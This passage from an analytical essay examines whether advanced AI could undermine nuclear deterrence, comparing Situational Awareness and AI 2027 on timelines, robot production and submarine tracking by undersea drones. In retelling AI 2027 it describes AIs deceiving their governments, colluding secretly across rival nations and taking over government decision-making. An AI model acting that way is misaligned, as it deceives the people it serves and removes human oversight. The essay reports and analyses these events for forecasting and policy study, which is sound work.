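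AI 2027 discusses nuclear war most directly in its account of February 2028, when American leaders ask an AI called Safer-3 to help them choose a strategy. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and AI 2027 presents it as a broadly trustworthy adviser, so its claims carry more weight than Agent-5's. It describes three options. America could hold back and let China overtake it. It could race, and "eventually" gain enough of an advantage to crush China militarily or destroy it from the inside without firing a shot. Or it could make a deal. Safer-3 warns that if America races, China might realise what is happening and start a war to prevent it, which could become nuclear. China is already making vague threats.

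This is the closest the scenario comes to Aschenbrenner's conclusion, because Safer-3, a credible character, believes that America could one day crush a nuclear-armed rival. Safer-3 even expects that, if deployed aggressively, it could advance civilisation by decades within a year or two, which is faster than the century of military progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner predicts. But it doesn't estimate when the advantage would be large enough or explain what would happen to China's missiles, and its advice treats them as a working threat for as long as the race lasts. Safer-3 is describing the dangerous period before the "no contest" outcome that Aschenbrenner predicts.

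After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this strategy "We win, they lose", which a footnote credits to the investor Marc Andreessen. Perhaps China won't go to war, and if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war turns nuclear. This reads as the President's reasoning rather than AI 2027's prediction. He is relying on a timely deal, not on drones or interceptors, to protect American cities, which makes sense only if China's deterrent still works.

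Russia reacts to the buildup with resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures". Given how many nuclear weapons Russia has, that could easily be a nuclear threat. AI 2027 never returns to the hint and doesn't explain how anyone deals with Russia, the country that would be hardest to disarm.

The race ends in a deal rather than a war. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4, the superintelligence that has replaced Safer-3. The two AIs divide up the resources of space between their sides, and DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. They also draw up a public peace treaty that a new AI will enforce. This AI is again called Consensus-1, but this version has to uphold the bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2. Both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only this AI. Safer-4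 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the public treaty.

AI 2027 says that once most of the chips on both sides have been replaced, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win "a tough civil war" against its own AI systems. This mechanism prevents war by controlling the forces that would fight it. As described, the treaty doesn't remove any nuclear weapons, and it is uncertain how well it would restrain a submarine crew or a missile battalion that could fire without help from AI. AI 2027 claims only that "enough hard power" would be on the treaty's side.

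One small detail in AI 2027 suggests that an American victory wouldn't be easy at this stage. In October 2028, as the treaty takes effect, video games and films show in "vivid and horrifying" detail what the war would have been like. These portrayals are weak evidence, even within the story, but they fit Safer-3's warning better than they fit a war without significant American casualties.

China's government falls around 2030. Its AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, which grow into a bloodless coup aided by drones and followed by elections. The AIs on both sides have planned this for years. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a world government called the United Nations but clearly under American control.

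AI 2027 doesn't mention China's nuclear weapons when the Chinese government falls. Presumably the new leaders inherit them. The old leaders would have found them hard to use anyway, since nuclear missiles offer little protection against a crowd in the capital or an unreliable computer system. China also keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, at least today, so a collapsing government would need time and loyal officers to prepare a launch. AI 2027 gives neither of these reasons, and it doesn't consider that an official who suspected American involvement might still have threatened to retaliate.

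### No arsenal is disarmed in either ending

No country destroys or disables another country's nuclear weapons in either ending of AI 2027. The scenario, including its footnotes and appendices, discusses some of the main parts of a nuclear force much more than others.

| Part of the force | What happens in the scenario | Who speaks | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Drones that could follow and sink them; crews who survive the 2030 attack, until drones kill them | The authors, in a list of ideas; the narrator | A rough number of drones, without a calculation |
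| Road-mobile launchers | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Nuclear command and control | AI enters military command in general; no mention of launch orders | The President, as a question; the authors and the narrator | Success in imagined wargames |
| Missile defence | New interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept | The narrator | None; neither side is clearly ahead |

AI 2027 follows the events that seemed most plausible to its authors after they explored many other branches, so the absence of a strike doesn't show that they consider one impossible. Aschenbrenner is most confident about a lead of a couple of years, which the scenario never creates. In the race ending, America is about three months ahead when Agent-5 takes over the planning. In the slowdown ending, it loses its lead and wins back only a small one. The AIs then make deals with each other before either country can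 test its advantage in war. The scenario therefore provides no evidence about how a two-year lead would affect a nuclear-armed rival.

AI 2027 sets a standard for detail that its nuclear passages don't meet. It explains in an appendix that much of the project's value would be lost if it simply claimed that a very intelligent system would find some way to win. When China steals an AI model from OpenBrain, AI 2027 describes how spies take about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The nuclear passages are far less detailed, and their claims that America could cause regime change or crush China militarily are abstract.

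AI 2027 is much more specific about how people lose control. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 because it gives excellent advice, and its influence spreads through government until almost nobody wants to oppose it. According to an appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This route to defeat requires nuclear-armed governments to hand their armed forces to an AI they have misjudged, but nobody has to find a submarine or stop a missile first.

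In a 2026 summary, Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" is stronger than the scenario supports, because an appendix leaves open whether the small committee in charge of America's AI would keep its power or give it up. In both endings, a few people or an AI control the world, apparently without anyone having defeated a nuclear arsenal by force.

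## When it would happen

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both give dates for the AI that is supposed to defeat nuclear deterrence and make claims about how fast new weapons would follow. Neither gives a year in which deterrence would fail, but these dates and claims imply a rough range. The range matters because a rival with ten years' warning can build quieter submarines and change its launch procedures, but with only one year it has to rely on the forces it already owns.

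### Situational Awareness: about 2030

Aschenbrenner's timeline starts with AGI, which the chapter summaries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published for one of his talks call "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He reaches that date by extending past trends. By his account, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The computing power behind the best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms add roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He argues that these gains, together with those from turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own, should produce a second jump of the same size by 2027.

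The next step is from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to take over AI research, and he thinks vastly superhuman systems will most likely follow within about a year, or a few years at most. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, another writer's condensed version, stresses that this requires AI to automate only AI research, not every job. On these figures, superintelligence would arrive around 2028, or around 2030 if the step is slow.

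Situational Awareness forecasts at least ten years of military progress in each calendar year. At that pace, a gap like the one in the Gulf War would take two or three years to open. It would open in 2030 or 2031 if the count starts in 2028, and in 2032 or 2033 if it starts in 2030.

The same calculation shows a difficulty with a two-year lead, because the leader's advantage grows only while the rival is still working at the old pace. The leader would be about ten years ahead in weapons one year after reaching superintelligence, and 20 years ahead only at the end of the second year, just as the rival reached superintelligence too. The gap might last after that, but the leader would then face an opponent that also had superintelligence.

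Aschenbrenner also allows for an earlier date and, less directly, for a later one. If a lead of months is enough, the date would be 2028 or 2029, though that would leave little time to build anything. The methods that need mass production, such as thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, suggest a later date. He says the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' "within at most a decade", which could mean as late as 2038. So 2030 or 2031 is a fair reading of his central claim, but he never states it, and his different methods of attack would not all be ready at once.

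### AI 2027: from late 2028 in the story, or the 2030s if AI develops more slowly

*AI 2027* is easier to date because it gives a month for each milestone. An appendix lists four milestones for the "race" ending, and the story adds two that concern weapons. The last two columns of the table adjust the dates for the team's range, which runs from five times slower to five times faster.

| Milestone | In the race ending | Five times slower | Five times faster |
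|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | March 2028 | January 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 | April 2030 | February 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | July 2031 | March 2027 |
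| Superintelligence | December 2027 | December 2031 | March 2027 |
| Agent-5 promises new weapons; a footnote suggests undersea drones | mid-2028 | mid-2032 | autumn 2027 |
| Both countries are full of new weapons | 2029 | 2033 | 2028 or early 2029 |

The figures in the first four rows come from counting the months from the start of January 2027 to the end of the month in question, then multiplying or dividing by five. Superintelligence takes 12 months in the story, so in the slow version it takes 60 and arrives at the end of 2031. The team's range covers only 2027, so the last two rows keep the story's interval between superintelligence and the weapons. If the military build-up also ran five times slower, the undersea drones would be an idea for mid-2034, and the world of new weapons would begin around 2037.

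The months given in *AI 2027* are more exact than the forecast behind them. For each step between milestones, the team estimated how long human researchers would need, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. A review in *Inference Magazine* reports that the supporting forecast put superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than the story does. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

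None of these dates marks the end of deterrence. AI 2027 gives no month in which anyone finishes the undersea drones, and its arms race ends with a deal in 2029. At the story's pace, America could have a fleet of them in late 2028 at the earliest, a few months after the idea comes up and about a year before the deal.

### From a design to a weapon

After a superintelligence designs drones that can sink submarines, someone still has to build them, test them and get them to the right part of the ocean. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland places this industrial buildup, or industrial explosion, about a year after the intelligence explosion.

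In AI 2027's race ending, the industrial buildup begins in mid-2028. America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual permits do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in to build factories. Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and the rest is split between consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

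*AI 2027* explains where such numbers come from in its slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain starts the same process in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares. In this ending, *AI 2027* projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, half a year sooner than in the race ending.

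The first figure assumes that a factory can make one robot in place of one car. This is a reasonable starting point, since many robots would be much lighter than a car and the count includes vehicles and fixed factory machines as well as humanoids. The second figure, a million a month, is harder to defend because it equals the output of all American car factories, so converting a tenth of them cannot explain it. OpenBrain would also need new factories, other converted industries or robots far simpler to make than cars, all within about four months.

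The main precedent is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries turned car factories over to planes and tanks. In AI 2027 the conversion goes about five times faster, so a change that took two years in wartime would take about five months, because superintelligences would manage the whole process and talk to every worker and supplier at the same time. AI 2027 also mentions a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. It discounts the remark heavily, and rightly, because the builders of a data centre install chips and generators that other companies have already made, while a new weapon may need parts that nobody makes yet.

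AI 2027 calls the factor of five "a reasonable guess" and describes it as very uncertain. The precedent supports the claim that conversion can be quick, but it doesn't establish how quick.

The other part of the reasoning is about how fast a robot economy could double in size. The world economy doubles about every 20 years. *AI 2027* argues that a robot economy could double in less than one year, based on a comparison between the weight of a car factory and the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The team estimates the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, adjusted for floor area, and gets well under a million tons. By this estimate, the plant produces its own weight in cars within months.

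This comparison leaves out most of what a car depends on. The Shanghai plant assembles steel, chips, batteries and motors made in other factories, and a self-reproducing economy would have to copy those factories too, along with the mines and power stations behind them. The team answers that the robots would trade with the ordinary economy at first and open their own mines later. That is a fair reply for the early years, when there is plenty of existing industry to draw on, but it means that growth in 2028 depends on how fast ordinary suppliers can deliver.

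*AI 2027* then cites plants and insects, which can double in weeks, and an imaginary alga that covers the oceans in two months. These examples show that physics permits very fast growth, but they don't help estimate when a weapon would arrive. The growth in the story is slower, at about 30 times the present rate, or one doubling every seven or eight months.

Testing may delay undersea drones more than a shortage of factories would, since a few thousand drones is a small order for an industry that makes 100,000 robots a month. A drone that has to follow a submarine through a patrol of two or three months needs at least one trial of that length. AI could run many trials at once and learn a lot from simulation, but it could not shorten any single trial. In AI 2027, the Agent-5 copies think about 200 times faster than people, so after half a year, in mid-2028, "a century has passed" inside their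 community. They would still have had only six months for trials at sea.

The slowdown ending includes some of this friction. In May 2028 the AIs have made decades' worth of design progress and the Pentagon gets priority for the new robots, but the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

Aschenbrenner's account of production is much less detailed. He doesn't estimate how many factories would convert to making robots, how long that would take or how quickly they could copy themselves. The only figure he gives is growth of tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy grows by only about 70% in two years, the lead he says would bring complete dominance. After ten years it is about 14 times its original size. An economy that doubles every year, as the robot zones in *AI 2027* would do even without outside trade, is four times its original size after two years and about a thousand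 times after ten.

Aschenbrenner could reply that weapons factories might grow much faster than the economy around them, as they did in the 1940s, but he would need to support that with an argument like the one about car factories. *Situational Awareness* asserts the production step without giving such an argument. *AI 2027* does argue for that step, though its argument depends on a guess.

### How the AI 2027 team has moved its dates

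The team's forecasts have moved away from 2027 and then back toward it. Most of them concern a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is similar to the superhuman coder, which the story places in March 2027.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 when the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* at the end of 2025. The model also includes a crude check based on revenue. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team gives this method some weight but doubts that revenue trends will hold for that long.

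Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first year with actual events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay superintelligence further unless AI itself made up the difference.

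By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Much of the change came from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He had also been so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he thought an AI that could reliably do tasks worth a year of human work might be enough. He had previously required three years.

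In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Their median dates for the arrival of the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They disagreed more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allows.

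The largest change came in November. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, says its main finding was that scores on a combined set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

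Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given it a less than 4% chance. All the contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The story has it in August 2027. The contributors' separate methods mostly give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

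In the new forecast, contributors put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Superintelligence is a higher standard, so by their estimates December 2027 is still early for it, though no longer an outlier.

Their change of mind also relies heavily on one study of one company. METR's figure for the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. As 凤凰网 notes, METR called AI's share a guess, and the public version of the study omits the evidence that growth in computing power cannot explain the change. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been so wrong.

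The study bears on an older objection to the dates. *Inference Magazine*'s review of *AI 2027* argues that AI research is limited more by experiments than by coders. Companies may have to test a new idea at ten or more sizes before they trust it in a large model, and each test can take days or weeks of scarce computing time. The reviewer expected a superhuman coder sometime from 2027 to 2035, and thought it would make research 1.2 to 3 times faster, compared with the fivefold gain in the team's forecast. If METR is right that AI below that level already provides a 1.7-fold gain, the lower half of the reviewer's range looks too cautious. The point about experiments still stands, and it matters more later in the scenario, where the claimed gains are 50-fold and above.

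Other forecasters have also revised their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many people who remain sceptical.

### The milestones in December 2026

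The first milestone in the table, the superhuman coder, is due in March 2027, three months from now. To justify that date, *AI 2027* suggested that AI might by then complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours half the time, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings away. At that pace, public models would reach year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028, with only 50% reliability. The companies' unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, and the pace may quicken, but on this measure March 2027 looks too early.

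OpenAI has measured automated research more directly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it reports that its agents completed 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do all of these tasks, and choose what to study, better than the best human researchers.

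OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, seven months after the date in AI 2027. If the target matches the story's milestone and later events keep the story's pace, superintelligence arrives in July 2028, the idea for the undersea drones comes in early 2029, and both countries have their new weapons from the second half of 2029. These dates are much closer to the original timeline than to the version that runs five times slower.

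Robots are further from what *AI 2027* describes. It assumes that by 2027 several companies, including Tesla, have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make more, which gives the AIs data to learn from. In November 2026 Google DeepMind, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. This is good evidence that robots can learn factory work, but it is far from car factories producing 100,000 robots a month, which OpenBrain starts arranging in February 2028 in the slowdown ending.

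A delay in robots would hold back some methods of attack more than others. Hacking needs no factories, and ordinary shipyards and electronics plants might be able to build a few thousand undersea drones. Building millions of interceptors, however, depends on the industrial explosion. If that started two years late, mass-produced missile defences would have to wait until after 2030, even if the software arrived on time.

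## Submarines: finding them and following them

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both predict that AI will expose missile submarines, but they describe different operations. In *Situational Awareness*, better sensors and analysis locate "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". In *AI 2027*, undersea drones find the submarines, tail them and wait to attack simultaneously. The difference matters because an obstacle that prevents finding a submarine may do little to prevent following it, and vice versa.

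Stefanick (2025), in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, defines the task as locating, identifying, tracking and potentially destroying missile submarines at sea. Aschenbrenner's sentence covers only locating them, while *AI 2027* assigns all four steps to the drones.

### Why a position is not enough

Suppose a satellite spots a submarine moving at five knots. Half an hour later the boat may be 2.5 nautical miles away in any direction. After a day it could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Bangladesh. A single sighting is therefore useful only if a weapon arrives very soon or sensors keep finding the boat.

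Govind Pimpale, one of the more optimistic writers on AI and submarine detection, accepts this. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects satellites to reveal submarines only temporarily and thinks only underwater drones could track them consistently. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's method needs something like the drones in *AI 2027* to follow submarines after finding them.

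Tailing can start where the submarine's position is known. Every submarine leaves from a known base, and some must pass through a narrow stretch of sea to reach open water. A pursuer waiting there doesn't have to search an ocean, but it then has to keep contact for weeks, despite bad weather and the submarine's attempts to evade it. If it loses contact in mid-ocean, it has to search for the submarine after all.

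The United States found and followed Soviet submarines during the Cold War, a precedent that neither text cites. According to Pimpale's longer essay, it laid underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet missile submarines had to pass in the 1960s and 1970s to get within range. The microphones gave a rough position, which American submarines and aircraft then narrowed down. American attack submarines also followed Soviet submarines out of port. A submarine's own propulsion noise makes it hard for its crew to hear a pursuer.

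Sources disagree about how well this worked. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who claimed to know where all the Soviet missile submarines were, in port or at sea. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and international security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the same period on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy agreed that the United States was better at tracking than people commonly acknowledge, but said it was never good enough for a disarming first strike. Both accounts could be true, since a Pacific commander would have been speaking mainly about the Pacific. Noisy Soviet boats and favourable geography made tracking easier, and the United States did much of it with crewed submarines that could stay at sea for months.

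Aschenbrenner writes about finding the "quietest" submarines, but his argument about China doesn't require that. According to Pimpale, experts widely consider China's Type 094 submarines noisier than Russia's. The United States might therefore be able to threaten the whole Chinese fleet even if it could find moderately noisy submarines but not the quietest ones. Even that is uncertain, because a retired American naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that the Chinese boats were not loud enough to find with high certainty at the start of a crisis.

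### What seawater permits

Winter-Levy puts the search area at tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and temperature, depth and the shape of the seabed distort it. Shipping adds more noise to the ocean every year, and designers keep making submarines quieter. Submarines are already so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

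More intelligence can help with part of this. In Winter-Levy's best case, software combines thousands of weak, noisy signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellite radar and intercepted messages, and picks out patterns that a human analyst would miss. This is the "analysis" half of Aschenbrenner's claim, and machine learning has often done well on this kind of problem. But software can only recover a signal that reaches the sensor. Pimpale expects better processing to extend the range of sonar, but he suspects that missile submarines would keep their advantage if only sonar improved.

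Physics limits the range at which magnetic sensors can detect submarines. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must become a thousand times more sensitive to reach ten times as far. According to Pimpale, conventional instruments detect a submarine from a few hundred metres, and a superconducting detector that China developed in 2017 could do so from 6 kilometres. AI might well design a better detector, but it cannot change the cube law, and a more sensitive instrument also picks up more of the natural magnetic noise around it. Past some point, further gains would have to come from filtering out that noise.

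Endurance is probably the worst problem for a tailing drone. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed uses eight times the power and covers only a quarter of the distance on the same battery. A nuclear submarine doesn't depend on a battery for propulsion, so it can outlast the drone. But a submarine that sprints makes more noise and leaves a larger wake, which might reveal it to other sensors. Better batteries would also help the drone, and AI could plausibly design the materials for them.

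The drones must also communicate to attack in unison. Very-low-frequency radio reaches only a few tens of metres below the surface. Lower frequencies go deeper but carry so little information that a full launch order to a submarine would take hours. A short code word, or a time agreed in advance, might be enough to start the attack. Getting a message back is harder. Before striking, the attacker needs to know which drones are still tracking their submarines, and a drone can report either by making a sound that the submarine may hear or by putting an antenna near the surface. Several drones behind each submarine would help, since one could go up to report while the others stayed down.

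AI might make all this equipment much cheaper. Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold, because so much of the price of aerospace products pays for intellectual work rather than materials. At two American launch companies he examined, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of his tenfold saving has to come from manufacturing and components. His example is a satellite navigation sensor that can cost over $100,000 but contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. The argument that prices could fall a lot is reasonable, but it is weaker for undersea drones, which have to survive pressure and corrosion for months and carry their own energy.

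### Dividing up a few thousand drones

*AI 2027* puts the number of drones at "perhaps a few thousand". The table divides three possible readings of that figure by the number of missile submarines in the fleets that America might want to disarm.

| Target | Submarines | With 2,000 drones | With 3,000 drones | With 5,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 333 each | 500 each | 833 each |
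| Russia | 13 | 154 each | 231 each | 385 each |
| Both | 19 | 105 each | 158 each | 263 each |

The fleet numbers are slightly uncertain, but this makes little difference. Breaking Defense (2026) cites analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies who say that China has launched a seventh and an eighth Type 094 submarine, though satellite images from early 2026 show only six. If China has eight, 3,000 drones come to 143 for each submarine in the two fleets. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that two Russian submarines are in overhaul at any time. Leaving those two out and counting six Chinese boats gives 176 drones for each of the remaining 17 submarines, some of which would also be in port.

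About 150 drones per submarine would be far too few to watch the open ocean with short-range sensors. If each drone could detect a submarine from 6 kilometres, like the Chinese magnetic detector, 3,000 of them would cover about 340,000 square kilometres at any moment. That is a little over 1% of ten million square miles (about 26 million square kilometres), the low end of Winter-Levy's range. Covering all of it would take roughly 230,000 drones, even with no overlap.

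If each drone could detect a submarine from just over 50 kilometres away, 3,000 drones would be enough. Some sonar systems that send out sound and listen for the echo already reach that far, according to Pimpale. But they tow equipment a mile long and reveal the searcher's position, so a drone using one could not follow a submarine in secret.

The number makes more sense for drones that wait outside ports and follow each submarine as it leaves. American patrols last 77 days on average. If a drone could follow a submarine for a week before its battery ran out, and three drones followed each submarine at all times, a patrol of that length would use up 33 drones. That would leave over 120 per submarine for losses, mistakes and waiting at other exits.

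Under the same assumptions, however, adding more drones would not solve the problem of range. A drone that travels at five knots for a week covers 840 nautical miles. If the submarine is that far from where the replacement drones start, each one arrives with an empty battery. The attacker would need drones with much better endurance, or ships and submarines nearby to launch replacements, though those vessels might give the operation away. So "a few thousand" is a believable size for a tailing force if a single drone can tail a submarine, but the division doesn't show whether it can. Spare drones also don't help much against a failure that affects all of them at once, such as a trick that fools the type of sensor they all use.

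### Countermeasures and guarded waters

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the submarines' owners to react, perhaps by jamming the sensors or using decoys, such as an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. If each boat left port with nine convincing decoys, the attacker's 158 drones would have to split up among ten targets, about 16 for each. A state doesn't need advanced AI to try this. But a loudspeaker lacks a steel hull and a nuclear reactor, so a drone close enough to measure more than sound might recognise the fake. A drone already following the submarine is better placed to do this than a distant sensor.

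Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had new missiles that could reach America from farther away, so it moved its patrols into nearby seas that its navy could protect. China is in a similar position today. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, submarines carrying the older JL-2 missile would have to sail close to Hawaii to threaten the American east coast, but the newer JL-3 may be able to reach it from Chinese coastal waters.

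Submarines that stay in guarded waters leave the attacker a much smaller area to search, and Pimpale notes that boats in shallow water are easier to detect by their wakes and heat. But the drones would have to operate among Chinese or Russian ships, aircraft and underwater sensors used to detect intruders. AI would improve those defences too, if the defender had access to it. The defences matter especially for *AI 2027*, because its drones have to get close and stay close, while a satellite could observe the same waters from orbit.

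An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, as Winter-Levy points out. It could practise tailing submarines in peacetime, as the US Navy did, and learn whether its drones lose contact, but it couldn't practise destroying every submarine at once. If the other navy caught a drone during a rehearsal, it would discover the plan.

The argument from countermeasures depends heavily on time. Decoys might take months to prepare, but Pimpale estimates that a new class of submarine would take five to seven years at best, even if AI did almost all the design work. New drones and satellites would be ready sooner, so a country's submarines might be exposed for a few years while their replacements were being built. Lalwani concedes that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus". The two objectors therefore disagree with the two texts at least as much about the speed of progress as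 about the difficulty of finding submarines at sea. Faster progress does less to answer the objection that physics limits detection in the open ocean.

### Could research make the sea transparent?

Pimpale makes the fullest case that AI could make submarines detectable. He expects this to come from using software to combine data from improved sonar, sensors for wakes, heat and magnetism, satellites and underwater drones, rather than from any single invention. He argues that most of the remaining work is in signal processing, simulation and drone navigation, which AI can speed up because researchers can test ideas on a computer instead of waiting for a ship. If AI also removes the bottlenecks in designing and deploying sensors, he thinks the sea could become sufficiently transparent in two to four years. His scenario requires only AI that can do most programming and office work, not superintelligence.

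He puts most weight on satellites because they can search without knowing roughly where a submarine is. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. But he says the radar method works only in certain conditions and the laser method needs clear weather. A submarine that stays slow and deep has a good chance of evading both. He regards the mass production of sensors as the greatest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires is factory workers' experience and manual skill.

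Other researchers have reached a very different conclusion. In the *International Security* article *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar would improve detection, and he expects that improvement to be gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick likewise expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years and thinks new technology will help them more than their hunters.

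Some studies also favour the hunters. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the ANU National Security College, warns on its title page that the task of keeping these submarines hidden "may be insuperable". More recently, the South China Morning Post reported on a study by Chinese defence scientists in which an AI-directed hunt cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. That hunt relied partly on sonar buoys dropped from helicopters, so the result applies to a local chase once the hunters are in the right area and doesn't show that anyone could search an ocean.

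Sanchez's and Stefanick's findings count against Aschenbrenner's claim, though perhaps less than they seem to, because both give their forecasts in calendar years. If AI compressed a century of military research into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, 20 years of progress would take two. Someone who accepts his premise about research speed can agree with Stefanick about the technology and still worry about the early 2030s. But faster research wouldn't overcome a physical limit, and Sanchez's negative verdict on most of the sensors suggests there are several such limits. Faster research would also help the submarines if their owner has comparable AI.

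The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) illustrates compressed research with a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. A decade at that pace would bring a century of ordinary progress, so sensors otherwise expected in 2130 would exist by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles. Before the last one's first deployment, detection science would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that boat retired, which implies retirement around 2080.

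As the illustration rightly shows, a navy that chooses a hull today must keep it for decades, while the other side can keep replacing its sensors. The example is about American submarines, and the paper names three NATO countries and Russia, but not China, as the states that treat hidden submarines as central to their deterrent.

The illustration is weak evidence that the sea will become transparent. Pruet and colleagues introduce the factor of ten as something to consider, avoid predicting dates, and write that the uncertainties are too large for anyone to estimate how much AI will speed up such research. They do point to real work. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from the background, and generative AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier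 to use at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

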